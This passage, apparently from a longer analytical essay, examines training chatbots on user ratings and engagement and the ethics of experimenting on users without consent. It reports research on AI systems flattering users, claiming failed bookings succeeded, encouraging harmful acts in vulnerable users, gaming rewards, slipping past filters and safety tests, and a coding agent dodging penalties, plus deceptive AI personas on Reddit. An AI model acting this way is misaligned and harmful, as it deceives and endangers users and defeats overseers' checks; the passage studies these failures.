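The penalty also depends on knowing the user's tastes, which no platform can observe. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how they would develop under a new policy. The model ranked the policies in the right order, but it overestimated the unpenalised RL system's combined score as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. The researchers could find the true figure because they were using a simulation, but a platform would have only the model's estimate, and an auditor would need the platform's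 logs to check it.

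## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it. The company had trained the update partly on users' ratings, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that they can press under an answer. Users of Meta's assistant can similarly attach a heart. Feeds have to infer from clicks what people thought of a post, but chatbots can also collect these explicit ratings, which cost the company nothing and come from people who know what they wanted. Each rating concerns one answer, so the horizon is also short. By the reasoning of the debate about feeds, such ratings should be one of the safer rewards based on human responses.

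### Users and raters

A rater in ordinary RLHF usually has no stake in the conversation she reads. If the answer advises somebody to quit his job, her own job isn't affected, and she scores the answer according to the company's guidelines. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging advice about her own life, in whatever mood the answer has left her. An answer can therefore earn a good score by helping her or by making her feel that it has helped.

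*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a user's rating can differ from the quality of the answer. People like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer at once, though its bad effects may take weeks to appear. They can't see everything a chatbot does, so they may not know that a booking failed, for example. Some may deliberately give harmful answers high ratings.

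The chatbot also has more to go on with a user. It normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only those tricks that work on raters on average. With a user it has her messages and sometimes a stored memory of earlier chats. Let $g(a,x)$ be the rating that trick $a$ gets from person $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a g(a,x)\right]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(a,x)\right].$$

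The left side is what a system can earn by fitting its tricks to each person, and the right side is the most it can earn by using one trick on everybody. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they also reveal information about who they are.

Raters are not perfect judges either. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that raters apply guidelines written by researchers and may not share everyday users' priorities. That is a serious point, and a company that ignored its users' complaints would make a worse product. But it is a better reason to listen to users than to make their approval the reward.

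### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as seeking human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate the answers, without improving the answers.

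OpenAI published two explanations. The first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training. Several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first post had presented such ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so OpenAI may have used them in some other way before the update.

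OpenAI's early assessment treated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause among several. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or reports results for an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't say how much the ratings contributed.

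An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the totals are $1.0+0.2w$ and $0.8+0.9w$, and the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.29. Training then pushes towards flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher.

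OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak independent evidence because the tests' measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for improving. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

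The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality faults, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Under these promises, OpenAI can still train on users' ratings.

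Two of the remedies in OpenAI's first post may also have drawbacks. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should penalise flattery that people come to regret. But rewarding satisfaction over a longer period also brings back the incentive to change what satisfies people. OpenAI also proposed more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Being able to choose a blunter chatbot gives users some protection against flattery, but a chatbot that adapts to each user's reactions can also learn which users to flatter.

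### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues ran a comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to one signal from users, the heart or "love" reaction, which appears on roughly one message in a thousand. Meta chose this signal partly because it was associated with users returning. In Han and colleagues' analysis, a user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up.

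The engineers collected a million conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict whether an answer would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. The engineers then used its predictions as a reward alongside two others based on paid raters' judgements, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

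| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

These are gains of 9.7% and 28% on a very rare reaction, and the smaller gain is only just statistically significant. Han and colleagues say their method largely maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a generous reading of the last row, where helpfulness fell by 16%. That percentage may overstate the loss, though. If the scores follow the usual formula for raters' preferences, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time.

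The word "bye" appears in the table because the most heavily trained version started using it at the wrong moments. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned from this to say goodbye. When a user typed gibberish, it wished him a lovely day, and it did the same after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is easy to leave, which is the opposite of the usual worry about engagement. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only for answers that also score well on helpfulness.

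The less visible changes matter more for the argument about manipulation. The answers became cheerier and used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave justified refusals low scores, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, and an attempt to filter such cases out of the training data barely helped. A reward with these faults favours warmth over accuracy in the conversations where people are most likely to be vulnerable. However, the experiment measured only hearts, tone and scores, not whether a cheerier companion left people better or worse off.

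Meta's internal review board for research compliance approved the study as posing minimal risk. The company relied on its terms of service to use the conversations, from which it had removed identifying details. A company's own board can stop a bad study, but Meta's is the kind the Common Rule requires, with a member from outside the institution, only if Meta chose to set it up that way.

### Conversation length at Chai

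Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots in the role of friends, mentors or fictional characters, used a cruder reward two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company openly optimised for engagement. In the simplest version, they counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it. They trained a small model on millions of replies labelled this way to predict which ones would keep people talking. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

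Irvine and colleagues report that this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. These figures come from A/B tests on Chai's users, though the paper is a rough draft in places, with an "X" where some results should be. Its most interesting comparison is between different ways of labelling a good reply. Each group contained at least 10,000 new users, whom the researchers followed for thirty days:

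| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Users apparently returned to a chatbot that gave them fewer replies they disliked, even if they didn't talk to it for long on any one day. So "engagement" covers more than one thing, and a rule against maximising session length would have barely affected Chai's most profitable option. As with Facebook's notifications, higher figures don't show whether people were better off.

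In these tests, Chai only picked among the chatbot's drafts and didn't retrain the chatbot by RL. Selection alone can still greatly change what users see. If one draft in ten flatters the user, and flattery always gets the top score, then picking the best of four drafts shows a flattering reply $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of the time. With sixteen drafts, it is 81%. A legal definition limited to changes in the chatbot's parameters would not cover this method.

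Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, reported in the press in March 2023, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai, according to his widow. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot's messages could have resulted from engagement training working against safety training. Another possible explanation is that companion apps attract more people who are already in distress.

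### Simulated users, two per cent of them exploitable

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users to find out whether such training can produce manipulation. They didn't use real people because repeated trials would have been expensive and, in the situations they cared about, ethically doubtful.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the top sixteenth of the conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of the first and less of the second, then collected new conversations with the updated version. There were four kinds of conversation:

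- In the therapy chats, a user described a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- In the booking chats, the booking software always failed, and the user, who couldn't see this, disliked hearing about errors.
- In the advice chats, a user was unsure about taking a harmful step. If he took it, he had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly.
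- In the political chats, the user liked agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four chatbots. The therapy chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medication and sell it for gambling money, and advised her on how to avoid detection. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk people out of their trips, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful step, and many more users took that step. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent harm. Runs of up to ten turns produced no clear increase in harm, but training was unstable at that length, so they are weak evidence of what better methods would do.

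Few real people would praise a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with most users rewarding sound advice and only a minority rewarding encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose, with invented effect sizes, that encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with the 2% of users who are exploitable and lowers it by 3 with everyone else. Encouraging everybody then changes the average rating by $0.02\times3-0.98\times3=-2.88$, so training would remove the behavior. Encouraging only the exploitable users raises the average by 0.06. The gain is tiny, but ratings from the other 98% don't fall, so training can keep the behavior.

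The chatbot does need a cue, because with these numbers encouragement earns more reward on average only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. In the main experiment the cue was plain: the chatbot saw a short profile that described exploitable users as gullible or overly dependent on it. The researchers then varied the cue in populations where half of the users were exploitable. When the profiles differed only in a favourite colour, red or blue, the chatbot learned the pattern even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the two groups started with identical messages and differed only in how they reacted, the chatbot gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% with the others. A cue this weak should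 produce less targeting when exploitable users are rarer, and Williams and colleagues also expect the proportions to depend on how common such users are.

The obvious weakness is that the researchers wrote the exploitable users into the experiment, much as the programmers of the simulated feeds did. Some of the set-ups are artificial, as the researchers admit about the advice chats and the software that never works. The models were small by the standards of 2024, although the same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment can't be used to estimate how often this happens in commercial chatbots. It does show that training can produce these behaviours if a minority of users reward bad advice and the model has some way of recognising them. It is hard to dispute that a service with hundreds of millions of users has such a minority. If 2% of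 ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been exploitable in this way, that would have been ten million people.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, even when three quarters of the training data came from safety datasets. But the models did better on standard safety tests, so the test results overstated how much safer the models had become.

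They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including a strict one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected replies into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking chats, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter didn't catch and a user is less likely to notice. In the therapy and political chats, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

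The trained models often scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. For the therapy chatbot with 2% exploitable users, there was no difference. These tests use the same prompts for every model, and the prompts may not contain the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. A better test would examine replies to the kinds of users in the model's training conversations, but only the developer has those conversations. Any law that relies on outside auditors would therefore need to give them access to the training data, or at least the right to run their tests on it.

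Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before replying, the notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what she had written. They also showed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. Language models' written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how they arrive at their answers, so such notes may not be good evidence of intent, though a prosecutor might use them that way. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from them.

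They oppose optimising for user feedback but expect it to continue, because companies have a financial reason to do it.

### Code completion at Cursor

Some products give a model little opportunity to manipulate users, even if it has an incentive to. The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests what a programmer might type next, and the programmer either presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a system that handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from these reactions. Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day, and it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

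In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

on average, so the system should stay silent unless that chance is above 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training follows the formula

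$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for suggestion $a$ in situation $s$. In words, each training step makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions that the current version has made itself, which is why Cursor kept releasing new versions. Here the training method requires continual experiments on users, though each experiment consists of a few words of grey text.

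The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the improvement came from interrupting them less. A reward that only counted acceptances would never have favored withholding a suggestion. The penalty for rejection makes the reward account for interruptions, which few engagement rewards do, although Facebook's penalty for each notification worked similarly.

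A system like this has little room to manipulate anyone. It can't flatter the programmer or learn about her troubles. She usually knows what she was about to write, and she can check whether the code runs. She may still accept a plausible line with a hidden flaw, and the system would be rewarded for it. But she would have missed the flaw through inattention, and repeating the mistake wouldn't change what she wants. A ban that treated all training on user reactions alike would cover this system as well as Chai's.

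In 2026 Cursor reported on live training of Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. At first the engineers discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoided a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which also carried no penalty. The booking chatbot in the simulations had learned to do much the same. Cursor describes each such attempt as a bug report that helps it improve the training. That is reasonable for faults that show up in the logs, such as broken commands, but bad advice that earned a thumbs-up is harder to find because the log records it as a success.

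## Experiments on users without consent: Facebook in 2012 and Reddit in 2024-25

In 2012, Facebook tested whether moods spread online by hiding some friends' posts from hundreds of thousands of users. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on Reddit under invented identities. Neither group told the people involved. In both cases the researchers planned the treatments in advance, so neither experiment used live reinforcement learning, and the complaints they raise are mainly about experimenting on people rather than about what a reward teaches a machine.

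### Emotional contagion on Facebook

The Facebook experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used the site in English. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people pick up moods from friends' posts without direct contact. Facebook's feed already left out much of what friends wrote, because there was more than anyone could read. During the experiment it also left out some positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Software classed a post as positive if it contained a word from a standard list of positive words. Each time someone opened the feed, it omitted each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. Omitted posts were still visible on the friend's own page.

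Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained positive words, a person who lost a tenth of her positive posts lost 4.68% of her feed, and should be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of posts of any kind.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Participants who posted at all wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect comes to about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues call the effects small, but add that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook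 in early 2013.

Facebook's experiment measured mood by counting positive and negative words, which is crude because "I'm not happy" contains a positive word. Nobody asked the participants how they felt, and an average over 689,003 people is little guide to how the week affected someone who was already depressed. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that it harmed people or that it didn't.

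The study also found a larger effect that drew less attention. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less, or six or seven fewer words each, while those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% less. The paper describes the experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests of what users find engaging, and this result was the useful one for that purpose.

### Why no board reviewed it

Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student there at the time of the study. Cornell's IRB concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research, so it did not need to review the study. According to the university's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to the results, not the data.

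Cornell's statement says its researchers only took part in initial discussions, analysed the results and worked on the manuscript, but the published paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. Someone who helps decide whose posts to hide has arguably taken part in the intervention, even if someone else runs the software. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, recalled a different explanation, according to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions and disputed papers. She told a journalist at *The Atlantic* that the authors' letter had claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". That description would suit researchers who had been given data from a study they had no part in.

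According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the study's publication caused an outcry because participants had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The Facebook paper had claimed that agreeing to the company's data policy constituted informed consent. But a general data policy doesn't explain the purpose, procedure or risks of a particular experiment, and Facebook's didn't list research among its uses of data until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

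In July 2014 the journal kept the paper, but its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. He still found it "a matter of concern" that the collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

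That October, Facebook announced clearer guidelines for its researchers, training for new staff, and an internal panel to review studies on sensitive subjects or particular groups of people. It did not promise to ask users for consent or let them opt out. The panel was made up of Facebook's own senior staff, so it could catch a study that would embarrass the company, but outsiders could not tell which studies it had approved.

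### Maryland's law on private research

Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook did have a legal obligation under House Bill 917, a 2002 Maryland law. The law requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even if the research receives no federal money. If the feed experiment was research and some of its subjects were in Maryland, Facebook needed a board's approval and either the users' informed consent or a waiver from the board.

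According to MediaPost, which covers the advertising business, the professors sent Maryland's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, a ten-page letter about Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. They asked him to seek a court order that would stop both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent. OkCupid had told some customers that they were better or worse matches than its formula predicted, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get along. It had also removed everyone's photographs for a day, as the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* mentions, and its chief executive had written about both under the title "We Experiment on Human Beings!"

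They also wrote to federal agencies. Grimmelmann says they told the Federal Trade Commission that Facebook's user agreement had not warned anyone about experiments, and complained to the federal office for research ethics about Cornell's review. He argues that university researchers with duties under the Common Rule can't avoid those duties by "IRB laundering", which means letting a private company run the part that would need approval. His account appears in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users*, which disputes his reading of the law.

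Both companies denied wrongdoing. As far as is publicly known, Gansler did not seek the order before his term ended in January 2015, and no court has ruled on the argument.

Even a favourable ruling would have left a weakness in the law. The law uses the federal definition of research, so it has the same gap for product tests. Facebook had published in a scientific journal, so it could hardly claim that it was only improving its product, but a company that ran the same test and told nobody could make that claim. The law would then restrict companies that publish their experiments more than those that don't, and company lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing.

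### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum has about 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. A member who changes her mind because of a comment marks it with a "delta". The Zurich researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive language models are. A delta is a better measure of persuasion than a click, because the member says her view has changed.

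The team posted from dozens of accounts over about four months, and a human read each comment before it was posted (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). There were more than 1,700 comments. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

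The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For the first, the language model saw only the post. For the second, it also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier writing on Reddit. The third came from a model trained on old comments that had earned deltas, so this part of the experiment did train a model on a record of human responses. The researchers' unpublished draft claimed that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments. That figure reflects both the quality of the arguments and the authority of made-up personal experiences. A comment about rape carries more weight when it appears to come from a survivor than when the same argument comes from a labelled chatbot.

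An ethics committee at the university had looked at the project in April 2024. The university later said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after the experiment. The moderators reported that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

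The researchers apologised to the moderators by email for breaking the rules, but said that the subject's importance had made the study crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules", as quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators called the study psychological manipulation, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They are not hostile to research, and Administrata's repost of the 404 Media article quotes them as saying that they had helped more than a dozen teams. They contrasted the Zurich study with one by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on an offline archive of the forum, so nobody on the forum had argued with a machine.

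Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment improper and highly unethical and said the company was considering legal action. After that, the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

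Anyone who proposes review boards for platforms has to explain why this one didn't prevent the experiment. It failed partly because it lacked power. The university described the committee's opinions as recommendations and said the researchers were responsible for following them. Under the Common Rule a board's approval is compulsory, so switching to personalised arguments without it would have been a violation in itself.

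Even a board with the power to stop the experiment might have allowed it. In the reply that the moderators quoted, the university judged the insights important and the risks, including trauma, minimal. A board under the Common Rule that agreed could have considered waiving consent, since people who know they are arguing with a machine are no longer in the same experiment. It would have had to find that the waiver did not harm the participants' rights or welfare. Many people would say that falsely telling someone that you were raped fails that test, but the decision would have depended on the board members' judgement.

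### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics at the American health system Geisinger, argues that much of the outrage about experiments is inconsistent. Companies and hospitals constantly impose untested policies on everyone, and few people complain. But when the same organisation gives half the people one policy and half another to find out which works better, people object, even though they would have accepted either policy if everyone had been given it. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion. She told Nautilus for *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that she worries the alternative to testing is relying on the intuitions of whoever runs the company or hospital.

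*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in sixteen studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections. Some read that he had safety precautions printed on doctors' badges, some that he put them on posters, and some that he assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Health professionals at Geisinger reacted much like the other participants.

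Participants also explained their ratings. In the four experiments where the researchers classified these explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that the people in it had not been asked or told, but fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy that the director simply imposed. About a quarter objected to experimenting itself, using phrases like "guinea pigs", while only one person out of 791 said anything similar about an imposed policy.

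*Critical Condition*, a paper by the marketing and psychology researchers Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, reached a contrary result. Across six studies, people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they found the experiment unacceptable too, but less so than the policy alone. In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn applied this to Facebook. He said users disliked the company filling their feeds with sad posts, and would have disliked it even more if Facebook had done it to everybody.

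The two groups disagree partly about arithmetic. In Meyer's studies each participant rated only one option, so the researchers compared the experiment's average with the average of each policy. Suppose half of the participants would give policy A a 5 and policy B a 3, and the other half the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If people judge an experiment by the part they like least, everyone gives it a 3, and it looks as though they dislike experiments. In general,

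$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(A,B)\right]\;\le\;\min\left(\mathbb{E}[A],\,\mathbb{E}[B]\right),$$

so a fair test has to compare the experiment with each person's own less-liked policy.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, compared ratings of the experiment with estimated ratings of each person's less-liked policy in seven of the nine scenarios. They made the estimates by pairing ratings from different participants, using new data on how closely one person's two ratings tend to agree. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer's own percentages for these scenarios are consistent with this result. In one about retirement plans, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test, which is roughly what one would expect if different people objected to each policy. Dietvorst and colleagues also thought that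 the two medical scenarios, which they left out of the re-analysis, were unfair to the experiment. For example, only the experimental version had a director who knew about two ways to save lives and used just one for each patient.

Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues then ran the test their critics had asked for and reported it in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). All 1,955 participants rated both policies and the experiment, and ranked the three.

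| Scenario | Less-liked policy | Experiment | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored below the policy that participants liked less, so the statistical objection can't fully explain the results. But many participants did not show the illusion. Across the scenarios, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, and 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options.

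The effect may also depend on wording. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis ran seven studies of medical scenarios with participants from several Western countries, and found the aversion to experiments only in the one that copied the original exactly, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the longer descriptions in the new studies might have made people pay less attention. Most likely, some people do dislike experiments as such, but how many do varies a good deal with the scenario and how researchers describe it.

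The logical point matters more than the surveys for the ethics of testing on users. If nobody would object to either of two button colours, it's hard to see what wrong a company does by testing both. This doesn't justify the Zurich experiment, because few members of r/changemyview would have accepted a policy of filling the forum with fictitious rape survivors. Facebook's experiment falls between these cases. Its ordinary feed also hid posts, with unknown effects on people's moods, but in the experiment Facebook hid cheerful posts because doing so might make people sadder.

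The argument can also support a stricter conclusion than Meyer's. If people consented to neither the test nor the imposed policy, one could ask for more scrutiny of both. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before an untested policy is imposed. The case for testing also depends on what the tester does with the result. In one version of the hospital scenario, the director promises to give all patients whichever option has the higher survival rate. A platform that tests two feeds may instead choose the one with the longer viewing time, and its users then bear the risk of an experiment that wasn't meant to find out what is good for them.

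### From a fixed protocol to continuous learning

Kramer and colleagues could have told a review board, on one page, which posts they would hide, how many people they would include, when the experiment would run and what question they were asking. Developers of an RL system that learns from its users could perhaps give the number of people in advance, but not the other details.

It has no end date. If a fixed test gives $n$ people a worse version that costs each of them $\delta$, the total cost is $n\delta$. A system that makes $N$ decisions a day and explores in a share $\varepsilon$ of them has, after $T$ days, cost people about

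$$\varepsilon N T\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is now the average loss from an exploratory decision. With a million decisions a day and 5% exploration, that means about 18 million exploratory decisions in a year. Engineers can lower $\varepsilon$ as the estimates improve, though seldom to zero. There is something to be said on the other side. A learning system can move people off a bad option as soon as the evidence turns against it, whereas a fixed protocol may keep half of them on it until the last day. What the learning system lacks is a day on which somebody has to look at the results and decide whether to go on.

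The set of treatments isn't fixed either. A feed that picks twenty posts a day from a thousand candidates can arrange them in about $10^{60}$ ways, and hardly any two users see the same posts in the same order. This was already partly true of the Zurich experiment, where a language model wrote each comment afresh, so no committee could have read the comments beforehand. The researchers read all 1,700 or so before posting them and still let through the comments from the invented survivors. Even that check is impossible for a product such as Cursor's, which handles 400 million requests a day.

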